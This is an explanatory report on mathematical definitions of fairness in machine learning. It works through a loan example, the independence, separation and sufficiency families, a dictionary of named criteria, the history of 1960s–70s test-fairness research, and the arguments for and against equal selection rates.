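# Mathematical definitions of fairness in machine learning

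## Predictions, groups and outcomes

Mathematical definitions of fairness in machine learning are formulas that specify when a prediction about people, or a decision based on one, counts as fair. Machine learning fits a rule to past cases so that it can be applied to new ones. Lenders use such rules to decide who gets credit, employers to sort job applications, and courts to predict whether a defendant will appear for trial. Psychometricians have studied the fairness of educational tests since the 1960s, and computer scientists have added dozens of definitions, many of which conflict.

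Nearly all mathematical definitions of fairness assume the same setting. For example, a bank knows certain features, X, of each loan applicant, such as income, debts and past repayments. It does not know the outcome, Y, which equals 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 if they would default. Each applicant also belongs to a group, A, defined by a sensitive attribute such as race or sex. A can also combine several attributes, so with two sexes and four racial categories it takes eight values.

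In *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) treat the population as a probability distribution, in effect a fixed table with a row for every kind of person and a weight for how common that kind is. Statements about fairness then become statements about proportions in the table. This is a large simplification because the weights never change, so in this model nothing the bank does can affect whether anyone repays. Real decisions often affect outcomes, as when a school predicts that a student will drop out and steps in with help, and the student stays.

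The bank uses the features to compute a score, R, which estimates how likely repayment is. The best possible score is r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the share of people with features x who would repay. This score is like a lookup table with an entry for every combination of features. No real dataset has enough people to fill every entry, so machine learning is largely a set of methods for approximating the table. A score can also be much cruder, such as the body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A doctor who flags everyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes is turning that score into a decision, though not a very accurate one, because the index tends to be too high for tall people.

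The cut-off of 30 is a threshold. In lending, the decision Ŷ ("Y-hat") is 1 (the bank grants the loan) when the score exceeds a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. The best t depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If both cost the same, the best threshold for an accurate score is one half. Barocas and colleagues suppose that a bad loan costs a lender six times what a good loan earns. An applicant who repays with probability p is then worth p − 6(1 − p) to the lender, which is positive only when p exceeds 6/7, or about 86%.

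### Four kinds of result

Suppose 1,000 people from group a and 1,000 from group b apply for a loan, and 600 in group a and 300 in group b would repay it. The lender's rule accepts 80% of the repayers and 20% of the defaulters in each group. Each applicant then falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the lender accepts them and whether they would repay.

Group a:

| | Accepted (Ŷ = 1) | Refused (Ŷ = 0) |
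|---|---|---|
| Would repay (Y = 1) | 480 true positives | 120 false negatives |
| Would default (Y = 0) | 80 false positives | 320 true negatives |

Group b:

| | Accepted (Ŷ = 1) | Refused (Ŷ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay (Y = 1) | 240 true positives | 60 false negatives |
| Would default (Y = 0) | 140 false positives | 560 true negatives |

The example assumes that the lender knows every applicant's outcome, but a real bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The outcome it records may also be a poor proxy for the one that matters.

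Every rate in the fairness literature is one of these counts, or a sum of them, divided by another sum. The true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), is the share of repayers who get a loan. The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of defaulters who get one. Subtracting these rates from 100% gives the false negative rate and the true negative rate, respectively. Predictive values condition on the prediction instead of the outcome. The positive predictive value, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1), is the share of loan recipients who repay.

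| Quantity | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (would repay, of all applicants) | 600/1,000 = 60% | 300/1,000 = 30% |
| Selection rate (accepted, of all applicants) | 560/1,000 = 56% | 380/1,000 = 38% |
| True positive rate (accepted, of repayers) | 480/600 = 80% | 240/300 = 80% |
| False positive rate (accepted, of defaulters) | 80/400 = 20% | 140/700 = 20% |
| Positive predictive value (repayers, of those accepted) | 480/560 = 86% | 240/380 = 63% |
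| Negative predictive value (defaulters, of those refused) | 320/440 = 73% | 560/620 = 90% |
| Accuracy (correct decisions, of all applicants) | 800/1,000 = 80% | 800/1,000 = 80% |

Some measures match across the groups and others do not. The definitions of fairness differ in which measures a fair lender must keep equal. Accuracy is the most familiar measure but the least informative. The rule is right about 800 people in each group, but in group a most of its mistakes are refusals of people who would repay, and in group b most are loans to people who default. A lender who refused everyone in group b without reading any applications would still be right 70% of the time.

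All of these figures except the base rates depend on the lender's threshold. If the lender raises it, fewer people get loans, and the true and false positive rates both fall or stay the same. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. It runs from the bottom left, where the lender accepts nobody, to the top right, where the lender accepts everybody. A good score bends the curve towards the top left, where repayers get loans and defaulters do not. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen repayer has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter. It is 1/2 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Each group has its own curve. In the example, both groups have a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 80%, though the lender may need a different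 threshold for each group to get those rates.

The meaning of "positive" varies between applications, and this accounts for much of what Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) call the field's "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation" in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, a catalogue of definitions. In their lending example, 1 stands for repayment and for granting the loan, both of which the applicant wants. In their pretrial example, 1 stands for re-arrest and for detention. A false positive in lending is therefore a loan to someone who defaults, while a false positive before trial is the detention of someone who would not have been re-arrested. The lending counterpart of that detainee is a false negative, an applicant who was refused a loan but would have repaid it. Usage varies even within lending, because people who build models to predict default often code default as 1.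 In this report's loan example, "positive" always means repayment or acceptance.

### Conditional independence

Two quantities are independent when knowing the value of one does not change the probabilities of the other. In the loan example, decision and group are not independent, because a member of group a has a 56% chance of getting a loan and a member of group b has a 38% chance.

Among repayers, the chance of a loan is 80% in both groups, and among defaulters it is 20% in both. Once a person's outcome is known, their group therefore gives no further information about the decision. This is written Ŷ ⊥ A | Y, which reads "Ŷ is independent of A given Y". In general, U ⊥ V | W means that P(U = u | V = v, W = w) = P(U = u | W = w) for all values that can occur together. The selection rates differ only because the groups have different shares of repayers and defaulters. The rate is 0.6 × 80%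 + 0.4 × 20% = 56% in one group and 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38% in the other.

The choice of which variable to condition on matters a great deal. When one conditions on the decision instead of the outcome, the groups differ again, since 86% of the accepted applicants in group a repay and only 63% of those in group b do. The statistical definitions of fairness fall into three families, according to which quantity must be independent of the group and which quantity, if any, is held fixed.

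### Deleting the group column

To stop a model from discriminating by race, many people first think of simply removing race from the data. This is called fairness through unawareness. The group is not an input, either when engineers fit the model or when the lender applies it. Mitchell and colleagues note that this is also a conditional independence statement, Ŷ ⊥ A | X. Two applicants with the same features get the same answer, whatever their groups.

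Anyone can check whether a model meets this definition by reading its list of inputs, and the definition matches a common understanding of discrimination. It also has legal support in the United States, where the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex. Lenders generally take this to mean that they must keep group data out of model building. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in American finance. Many described a firewall between the people who build credit models, who never see applicants' race or sex, and a separate team that holds those data and tests the finished models. At one institution, modellers can run an automatic bias check only a limited number of times, because with 150 runs they might work out the demographic data from the results.

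The weakness of the whole approach is that other data also contain information about the group. Barocas and colleagues give the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which in the United States were slightly correlated with being female. One visit is almost no help in guessing a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many such hints, and they plot how guesses about group membership become more accurate as the hints accumulate.

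In an idealised case, it is easy to calculate how accurately a person's group can be guessed from n features. The two groups are equally common, and the features are independent, each with a bell-shaped distribution in both groups and averages that differ by only 0.2 standard deviations. When the n features are added up, the distance between the group averages grows n-fold, while the spread within each group grows only by a factor of √n, so the averages end up 0.2√n standard deviations apart. *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (Theisen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives the formula for the lowest achievable error in this case, which implies an accuracy of Φ(0.1√n), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The best guess is right 54% of the time with one feature, 69% with 25, 84% with 100 and 98% with 400.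 Real features carry overlapping information, so accuracy usually rises more slowly in practice.

A model reconstructs the group when doing so helps to predict the outcome, because training favors whatever improves accuracy. Barocas and colleagues imagine a start-up that predicts income from DNA. DNA encodes ancestry, and ancestry correlates with income in countries such as the United States, so a model that predicts income better than chance would probably be using ancestry, even if nobody intended it to. When the remaining features encode the group this thoroughly, deleting the group column yields essentially the same model.

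Removing the group variable from a model can even accompany a wider gap between the groups' average predictions. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text for Stanford's MS&E 125, simulates 5,000 people in two groups. Their outcome depends on an underlying trait, which can be thought of as ability to repay, and to a lesser degree on their group. A third variable, similar to a ZIP code, reflects both. A model given the group, the trait and the ZIP code produced average predictions 10.5 percentage points apart, the same as the actual gap in outcomes. A model given only the ZIP code produced averages 14.7 points apart. In the simulation, membership of one group raises the ZIP code variable as much as a full unit of ability does, but raises actual repayment only as much as half a unit does. The second model therefore overestimates that group's repayment. Because this model lacked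 the ability variable as well as the group variable, the figures do not show the effect of removing the group alone.

Lenders already try to delete proxies as well, meaning the features that stand in for the group. A regulator told Black and colleagues that institutions keep "green and yellow and red lists for variables", with red for those a model may not use. Sharma (2026), an employee of the lending company Upstart, proposes a more exact test in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*. It flags a feature if any range of its values contains too high a share of group members. The cut-off for that share has to depend on the size of the group. With a flat cut-off of 95%, a feature is flagged for a group that makes up half the population when some range of values is 19 times as common among its members as among other people. For a group that makes up 3% of the population, the range has to be 614 times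 as common.

Screening of this kind catches surnames and ZIP codes but misses combinations of weak hints, because it tests features one at a time. In the calculation above, none of the 400 features would come near such a threshold, yet together they identify the group almost perfectly. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) likewise distinguishes single revealing features, such as the name on a CV, from revealing combinations, such as a browsing history. Many proxies also carry legitimate information about repayment, so a lender who removes them predicts less accurately.

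In some datasets, typically small ones that researchers have assembled by hand, the other features contain little information about group membership. Deleting the group column from these datasets does change the predictions, though not always for the better. For example, the right medication sometimes depends on race, when race is correlated with some underlying cause, and Barocas and colleagues point out that a prescription rule that ignores race can harm the patient.

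None of this makes unawareness a bad rule for lenders, but a list of inputs cannot show whether a model treats two groups alike. Lenders or regulators have to compare its results across the groups. However, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised a rule in April 2026 ending its own use of statistical disparities as evidence of discrimination under the 1974 Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the Act itself as covering such disparities. Lenders who do compare results often have no record of their applicants' race. Many estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses a person's surname and address to calculate the probability that they belong to each racial group. The method is useful for testing because these two ordinary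 entries on a loan application already contain much of the information that a record of race would provide.

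## The three families and the definitions they contain

Barocas and colleagues sort the many statistical definitions of fairness into three families, according to which quantity the definitions compare across groups: the selection rate, the error rates, or the frequency of the positive outcome among people with the same score. A statement of independence or conditional independence summarizes each family.

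| | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in every group | Selection rate | True and false positive rates | Outcome frequency at each score |
| Statement | R ⊥ A | R ⊥ A ∣ Y | Y ⊥ A ∣ R |
| Intuition | All groups have an equal claim to the thing on offer. | People with the same outcome should have the same chances, whatever their group. | A score should mean the same thing for everyone who has it. |
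| In the loan example | Violated: the lender accepts 56% of one group and 38% of the other | Satisfied: the lender accepts 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups | Violated: 86% of accepted applicants repay in one group and 63% in the other |

For a yes-or-no decision, Ŷ replaces R. Sufficiency then means that the groups have the same positive predictive value and the same negative predictive value.

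The three families are what remain after ruling out three of the six possible independence statements about group (A), score (R) and outcome (Y). There are six because each of the three pairs can be independent either unconditionally or given the third variable. One statement, Y ⊥ A, means that the groups have equal base rates, which no choice of score can change. Two others, R ⊥ Y and R ⊥ Y | A, describe a score that carries no information about the outcome, either overall or within each group. The remaining three are independence (R ⊥ A), separation (R ⊥ A | Y) and sufficiency (Y ⊥ A | R).

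Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) explain in *The Pokémon Theorem* that, for a score, independence requires equal selection rates at every threshold and separation requires equal error rates at every threshold. Many researchers check only the threshold in use. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026), for example, defines independence at a single threshold, so a score that meets the definition at 0.5 might fail it at 0.6.

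### A dictionary of criteria

Barocas and colleagues include a dictionary that matches each named definition to the closest family, and they mark it as equivalent to the family's criterion or a relaxation of it. Most of the modern entries date from 2016 and 2017, when several teams published overlapping definitions under different names.

| Name | Author and year | Family | Relation | Requirement |
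|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Calders and colleagues, 2009 | Independence | Equivalent | Same distribution of scores or decisions |
| Demographic parity, group fairness | None given | Independence | Equivalent | Equal selection rates |
| Conditional statistical parity | Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2017 | Independence | Relaxation | Equal selection rates among people who share certain legitimate features |
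| Darlington's criterion 4 | Darlington, 1971 | Independence | Relaxation | No correlation between group and score |
| Equalised odds | Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016 | Separation | Equivalent | Equal true and false positive rates |
| Conditional procedure accuracy | Berk and colleagues, 2017 | Separation | Equivalent | Same as equalised odds |
| Avoiding disparate mistreatment | Zafar and colleagues, 2017 | Separation | Equivalent | Same as equalised odds |
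| Equal opportunity | Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016 | Separation | Relaxation | Equal true positive rates |
| Predictive equality | Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2017 | Separation | Relaxation | Equal false positive rates |
| Balance for the positive class | Kleinberg and colleagues, 2016 | Separation | Relaxation | Equal average scores among people with the positive outcome |
| Balance for the negative class | Kleinberg and colleagues, 2016 | Separation | Relaxation | Equal average scores among people with the negative outcome |
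| Equalised correlations | Woodworth and colleagues, 2017 | Separation | Relaxation | Separation restated with correlations |
| Darlington's criterion 3 | Darlington, 1971 | Separation | Relaxation | No correlation between group and score after adjusting for the outcome |
| Calibration within groups | Chouldechova, 2016 | Sufficiency | Equivalent | A fraction r of the people with score r have the positive outcome, in every group |
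| Conditional use accuracy | Berk and colleagues, 2017 | Sufficiency | Equivalent | Equal positive and negative predictive values |
| Predictive parity | Chouldechova, 2016 | Sufficiency | Relaxation | Equal positive predictive values |
| Cleary's model | Cleary, 1966 | Sufficiency | Relaxation | One regression line predicts the outcome equally well for every group |
| Darlington's criteria 1 and 2 | Darlington, 1971 | Sufficiency | Relaxation | Two correlation formulas, explained below |

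Not every definition called a "relaxation" is logically weaker than the original. Equal opportunity is weaker than equalised odds because it requires only one of the two rates to be equal, but conditional statistical parity is not weaker than independence. Suppose that 75% of group a and 25% of group b have high incomes. A bank accepts 60% of the high earners and 20% of the low earners in group a, and 80% and 40% in group b. It accepts half of each group, which satisfies independence, but it violates conditional statistical parity given income because the groups' acceptance rates differ at both income levels.

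Equal predictive values are equivalent to sufficiency for the decision, but a score can satisfy sufficiency even when the decisions based on it do not. If a score satisfies independence or separation, the decisions based on it do too, as long as every group faces the same threshold.

### How other reviews divide the field

Mitchell and colleagues start their catalogue with single-threshold fairness, which gives people with the same score the same decision, whatever their group, and does not compare rates. If the score is accurate and the value of each decision depends only on that person's outcome, this rule also gives the decision-maker the best achievable result within each group. Mitchell and colleagues then distinguish definitions that compare predictions with outcomes, those that use only decisions, and those that need a measure of similarity or a causal model.

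Separation and sufficiency reflect different points of view. Separation requires equal error rates, which matter to the people being judged. For example, a defendant who would not be re-arrested wants the same chance of release as any other such defendant. Sufficiency requires equal predictive values, which suit the decision-maker. When deciding, the decision-maker knows the prediction but not the outcome, and so groups people by prediction.

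Their catalogue also contains definitions that fit none of the families. These include equal accuracy, equal areas under the ROC curve, and Berk and colleagues' treatment equality, which requires the same ratio of false negatives to false positives in every group. The lender in the loan example satisfies equal accuracy, with 80% in both groups. It fails treatment equality, with 120 false negatives to 80 false positives in group a (a ratio of 1.5) and 60 to 140 in group b (0.43). The ratios differ despite equal error rates because group a has more repayers to refuse and fewer defaulters to accept.

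In *Fairness Definitions Explained*, Verma and Rubin (2018) sort 20 definitions by the quantities each formula uses. Some use only the decision, some compare the decision with the outcome, and some compare the score with the outcome. This groups equalised odds with predictive parity, although equalised odds belongs to separation and predictive parity to sufficiency. Definitions based on similar individuals and those based on causal graphs are grouped separately.

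By 2026 the threefold scheme had become the usual way to present group fairness. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the main group criteria and treats individual fairness as a rival approach. It also mentions group measures outside the scheme, such as how much exposure each group gets. The earlier surveys it lists include Caton and Haas (2024), which organises methods for reducing bias by whether engineers intervene before, during or after training. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) uses the same three families and places counterfactual fairness outside them, along with maxmin fairness, which gives priority to the individuals with the worst chances.

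Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, add accuracy as a fourth heading. They also extend the scheme to decisions with more than two possible results, such as credit tiers or levels of urgency in a hospital. They conclude that demographic parity and equalised odds extend to these cases, but equal opportunity and predictive equality do not. The latter two definitions depend on having one positive and one negative outcome.

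The names are less settled than the families:

- "Group fairness" is a synonym for demographic parity in the dictionary, but Benítez-Peña and colleagues use it for all the statistical criteria together.
- "Predictive parity" means equal positive predictive values in the dictionary. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) treats it as another name for sufficiency as a whole.
- "Avoiding disparate mistreatment" is equalised odds in the dictionary, while Mitchell and colleagues apply it to equal error rates, equal predictive values and equal accuracy alike.
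- "Calibration" in Verma and Rubin's list requires only that a score of 0.7 mean the same in both groups. They use "well-calibration" for the stronger demand that 70% of the people with that score have the positive outcome.

Formulas can also be wrong. Benítez-Peña and colleagues define predictive parity with a formula that compares true positive rates, which makes it identical to equal opportunity. Their formula for equalised odds averages the gaps in the true and false positive rates without taking absolute values. If one group's true positive rate is 10 percentage points higher than the other's and its false positive rate is 10 points lower, the gaps cancel out and the model appears to satisfy the criterion. Studies may use the same name for different formulas, so comparing their results requires checking the formulas rather than relying on the names.

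### Sixteen verdicts on one model

Verma and Rubin tested a single model against the definitions on their list to see how much the results differ. They used the German Credit Dataset, which describes 1,000 loan applicants and records whether each had a good or bad credit score. They trained a logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, and included the applicants' sex as an input. Because the data contain no single women, they compared married and divorced women with married and divorced men. "Positive" here means a good credit score.

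| Measure | Family | Men | Women | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Independence | 0.81 | 0.75 | Fails |
| Selection rate, given loan amount, credit history, employment and age | Independence, relaxed | 0.46 | 0.49 | Passes |
| True positive rate | Separation, relaxed | 0.86 | 0.86 | Passes |
| False positive rate | Separation, relaxed | 0.70 | 0.55 | Fails |
| Both of these error measures together | Separation | as above | as above | Fails |
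| Average score of people with good credit | Separation, relaxed | 0.72 | 0.72 | Passes |
| Average score of people with bad credit | Separation, relaxed | 0.61 | 0.52 | Fails |
| Positive predictive value | Sufficiency, relaxed | 0.73 | 0.74 | Passes |
| Positive and negative predictive values together | Sufficiency | 0.73 and 0.49 | 0.74 and 0.63 | Fails |
| Accuracy | None | 0.68 | 0.71 | Passes |
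| Ratio of false negatives to false positives | None | 0.56 | 0.62 | Fails |

The model partly satisfied the two versions of calibration, because the groups matched at high scores but not at low ones. It failed two of the three definitions based on similar individuals. When Verma and Rubin switched only an applicant's recorded sex, the decision changed in 8.8% of cases. They did not test the four causal definitions, which require assumptions about what influences what. In total, the model satisfied six definitions, partly satisfied two, failed eight and was not tested on four.

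The model does not fully satisfy the central criterion of any of the three families, and each definition it does satisfy is a relaxed version of one of those criteria. A bank could call the model fair by citing correct figures for equal opportunity or predictive parity, and a critic could call it unfair by citing equally correct figures for demographic parity or predictive equality.

The verdicts also depend on how large a gap counts as a failure. Verma and Rubin set no fixed margin, but they passed the model on accuracy with a gap of 0.03 and failed it on selection rates with a gap of 0.06. Yet the women's selection rate is 93% of the men's, well above the 80% benchmark often used in American discussions of disparate impact. The verdict on treatment equality is especially shaky, since the study's own error rates and accuracy imply ratios of about 0.42 for men and 0.44 for women, much closer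 together than the reported ratios. Ferrara objects more generally to comparing a single figure with a fixed cut-off, because a gap can easily be noise when groups are small, and proposes statistical tests that account for group size.

Fairness through unawareness is the only similarity-based definition that the classifier satisfied, but this result is weaker evidence than Verma and Rubin suggest. They retrained the model without sex, paired each applicant with an otherwise identical one of the opposite sex, and found that both applicants in every pair got the same decision. They concluded that no other feature was acting as a proxy for sex. But the applicants in each pair differ only in sex, so a model without sex as an input must give them the same decision even if it uses proxies.

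### The same definitions, fifty years earlier

Many of these criteria predate the machine learning industry. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade discrimination by employers and institutions that received federal money, and critics soon asked whether the tests used for hiring and college admission complied. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces the research that followed between 1966 and 1976. In that research, R was a test score and the outcome Y was later success at college or work.

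T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service gave the first quantitative definition of test bias. Cleary's method fits one regression line for all students that predicts college grades from test scores. The test is biased against a group if the line consistently predicts lower grades than the group's members earn. Cleary compared Black and white students at three state-supported colleges and found little evidence that the SAT, the American college admission test, was biased in this sense. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they received.

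Cleary's criterion resembles sufficiency, since under both the group should add nothing to the prediction once the score is known. Barocas and colleagues say that Cleary's criterion follows from sufficiency, but Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that this does not hold in general. It can fail because Cleary used straight lines to predict grades from scores. If grades rise steeply at low scores and level off at high ones, a straight line will give wrong predictions for a group whose members mostly have low scores, even when students with equal scores do equally well in every group.

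Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could meet Cleary's standard and still select too few people from the lower-scoring group. His alternative requires the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed to be the same in every group. In the loan example this ratio is 560/600 = 0.93 for group a and 380/300 = 1.27 for group b, so the lender favours group b by this standard. None of the three modern families contains Thorndike's criterion. The criterion also shifted attention from the test itself to how it is used, because an employer can satisfy it by setting a different pass mark for each group.

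Einhorn and Bass, also in 1971, required that people scoring exactly at the pass mark have the same chance of success in every group. This is sufficiency checked at one score. Barocas and colleagues credit Einhorn and Bass with equal positive predictive values, which concern everyone above the pass mark, but Hutchinson and Mitchell trace that definition to Robert Linn in 1973. The two definitions can give different results, because two groups can have the same chance of success at the pass mark but different average success rates above it.

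Richard Darlington put the competing ideas into a common notation based on correlations that same year. A correlation, written ρ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Each of Darlington's four formulas fixes how strongly the test score may correlate with the group. The table applies the formulas to a case where the correlation is 0.2 between group and outcome and 0.5 between score and outcome.

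| Formula | Origin or motive | Permitted correlation of score and group | Modern relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y) / ρ(R,Y) | Cleary's criterion | 0.4 | Sufficiency |
| 2. ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y) | Thorndike's criterion | 0.2 | None |
| 3. ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y) × ρ(R,Y) | The group affects the score only through the outcome | 0.1 | Separation |
| 4. ρ(A,R) = 0 | No link between group and score | 0 | Independence |

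The correspondence with the modern families is exact only when the variables follow a joint normal distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. The formulas still show that as a test becomes a worse predictor, Cleary's criterion requires a stronger correlation between score and group, while the criterion related to separation requires a weaker one. If the correlation between score and outcome falls to 0.1, Cleary's formula requires the correlation between score and group to be 2. No correlation can exceed 1, so no test that weak could be fair by that standard.

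Thorndike's value is the geometric mean of the values for Cleary's criterion and the relative of separation, so it always lies between them. Darlington warned of this middle position that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody". The criterion's place in the modern scheme is also unclear. Barocas and colleagues list it in their dictionary as a relaxation of sufficiency, but their notes call it incomparable to sufficiency. Hutchinson and Mitchell give it no counterpart in their main comparison but pair it with independence elsewhere. Its formula supports leaving it out of all three families.

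The remaining modern criteria soon followed. Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, which Hardt, Price and Srebro reintroduced as equal opportunity in 2016. In 1976 Petersen and Novick described equalised odds, as well as equal positive and negative predictive values. They recommended neither criterion, partly because they believed that equalised odds required equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that this was a mistake. The loan example is a counterexample, because its groups have equal error rates but base rates of 60% and 30%.

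Research on quantitative definitions of fair tests seems to have stopped after Petersen and Novick's article led a special issue of the *Journal of Educational Measurement*. Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute this largely to the lack of an agreed way to choose between competing definitions. Several researchers had come to think the choice depended on values, which statistics could not supply. Linn wrote in 1976 that the values implicit in the models had to be dealt with explicitly. Petersen and Novick wanted to replace group criteria with a calculation of social benefit that would give explicit weight to reducing disadvantage. In 2001, Cole called the results of this research disappointing and added that the profession's views of fairness often conflicted with the public's.

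This explanation fits what the participants wrote, although the timing alone cannot prove it. The field also had an easier problem to turn to. From the late 1970s, test designers concentrated on checking whether people of equal ability had the same chance of answering each individual question correctly, whatever their group. This has the form of separation, with a single question in place of the score. But designers usually measured ability by the total score on the same test, so they could miss a bias shared by all the questions.

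The independence criterion was briefly US government policy. In 1981 the US Employment Service began converting applicants' test results into ranks within their own ethnic group. This gives every group the same distribution of scores, which satisfies independence in its full form. Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

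## Independence: equal selection rates

Independence (R ⊥ A) requires the same distribution of scores in every group or, for yes-or-no decisions, the same selection rate: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b). The lender in the loan example violates independence because its selection rates are 56% and 38%.

Selection rates are almost never exactly equal in real data, so researchers usually allow a margin, ε. Barocas and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

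| Relaxation | Condition | Value in the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | The higher rate minus the lower rate is at most ε | 0.56 − 0.38 = 0.18 |
| Ratio | The lower rate divided by the higher rate is at least 1 − ε | 0.38/0.56 = 0.68 |
| Mutual information | I(A; Ŷ) is at most ε | 0.024 bits |

Mutual information measures how much one learns about a person's group from the decision, or the reverse. The formula is I(A; Ŷ) = H(A) + H(Ŷ) − H(A, Ŷ), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Mutual information is zero only when group and decision are independent. Identifying which of two equally large groups someone belongs to takes one bit, and the lender's decision provides 0.024 bits. This measure also works for scores and for any number of groups, but few people can judge how unfair 0.024 bits is.

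The difference and the ratio can give opposite verdicts. Researchers commonly treat a difference below 0.1 or a ratio of at least 0.8 as acceptable. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) applies these thresholds to eight evaluations. An employer who hires 2% of one group and 1% of another passes on the difference (0.01) but fails on the ratio (0.5). With rates of 90% and 76%, the employer fails on the difference (0.14) but passes on the ratio (0.84). The ratio also depends on whether one counts acceptances or refusals. Acceptance rates of 98% and 96% have a ratio of 0.98, but the corresponding refusal rates of 2% and 4% have a ratio of 0.5.

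A score that satisfies independence guarantees equal selection rates only when the same threshold is applied to every group. Suppose the scores in both groups are evenly distributed from 0 to 1. A common threshold of 0.5 selects half of each group, but raising the threshold to 0.6 for group b alone reduces that group's selection rate to 40%.

Most scores do not satisfy independence. The simplest way to equalise selection rates is then to set a separate threshold for each group, which requires the lender to know each applicant's group and openly use a lower threshold for one group. Alternatively, engineers can transform the features before training so that together they carry no information about the group. Any model that uses only the transformed features then satisfies independence.

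### The case for equal selection rates

The most direct argument for equal selection rates is that the groups have an equal claim to what is being allocated. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, imagine a flood in which an algorithm decides where to send rescue drones. One group lives mostly in a dense city and the other mostly in the suburbs. A drone sent to the city is more likely to save someone, so an algorithm that maximises rescues might give city residents ten times the suburban residents' chance of survival. Nobody deserves rescue less for living in a suburb, so they conclude that fairness calls for equal chances here, even if no injustice led the groups to live where they do. They would still accept some inequality to save more lives.

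Another argument for parity is that a difference between groups in the data may be inaccurate or unjust. Suppose women had worse credit records than men. Hertweck and colleagues take two possible explanations from the philosopher Reuben Binns. Lenders may have let men pay late without recording it, which would make the records wrong. Or women may more often be single parents, which makes repayment harder. The records would then be right, but the difference could still be unjust. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends parity when the recorded outcome is untrustworthy, as in the first situation. I find the second a weaker case for parity in lending, because a loan does not make childcare cheaper, and a borrower who cannot repay it defaults.

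 The argument is stronger for goods that help people catch up, such as a place on a training course.

Defenders can also argue that individuals differ but groups do not. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas and colleagues, describes the view that people vary in ability and ambition, but that these differences should cancel out across large groups. A decision-maker may then treat individuals differently as long as the benefits come out even between groups. This answers the usual complaint that equal outcomes leave no room for merit. The argument is weaker for a particular pool of loan applicants, because they are not a random sample of their group, and their present ability to repay can differ between groups even if their potential at birth did not.

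Parity has practical advantages too. An auditor can check it using only the decisions and people's group membership, without knowing outcomes such as whether the applicants a bank refused would have repaid. Parity also deals with proxies. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) point out in *Fairness Through Awareness* that a decision that satisfies parity exactly carries no information about group membership, even if the model combined many features that each weakly predict it. Barocas and colleagues add that parity is popular partly because it is often the easiest criterion to handle mathematically.

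### Equal rates with unequal outcomes

The most common objection to independence is that it does not take the outcome into account. To raise group b's selection rate to 56%, the lender must accept 560 of its members, of whom at most 300 will repay. At least 260 will default, compared with 140 under the present rule. The actual number of defaults would probably be higher, because only 60 of the 620 people the lender now refuses in group b would repay. If it picked the extra 180 borrowers from them at random, about 17 would repay.

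The lender could instead accept fewer people in group a, since independence requires equal acceptance rates but not any particular rate. The table shows the fewest mistakes possible at three rates, each applied to both groups, if the lender knew in advance who would repay.

| Selection rate in both groups | Repayers refused in group a | Defaulters accepted in group b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 40 | 260 | 300 |
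| 47% | 130 | 170 | 300 |
| 38% | 220 | 80 | 300 |

The total number of errors is the same at every common selection rate between 30% and 60%, because the 30-percentage-point gap between the base rates amounts to 300 people in 1,000. The total is larger outside that range. A perfect predictor would therefore violate independence, and a lender that required equal selection rates could be right about at most 85% of applicants.

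Defenders who argue that the recorded defaults are wrong can reply that some of these 300 mistakes were correct decisions. Those who argue that the groups have an equal claim to the good regardless of the outcome, as in the flood, can reply that equal selection rates justify the mistakes. Neither reply helps much when the recorded outcomes are accurate and a positive decision harms the people for whom it is wrong.

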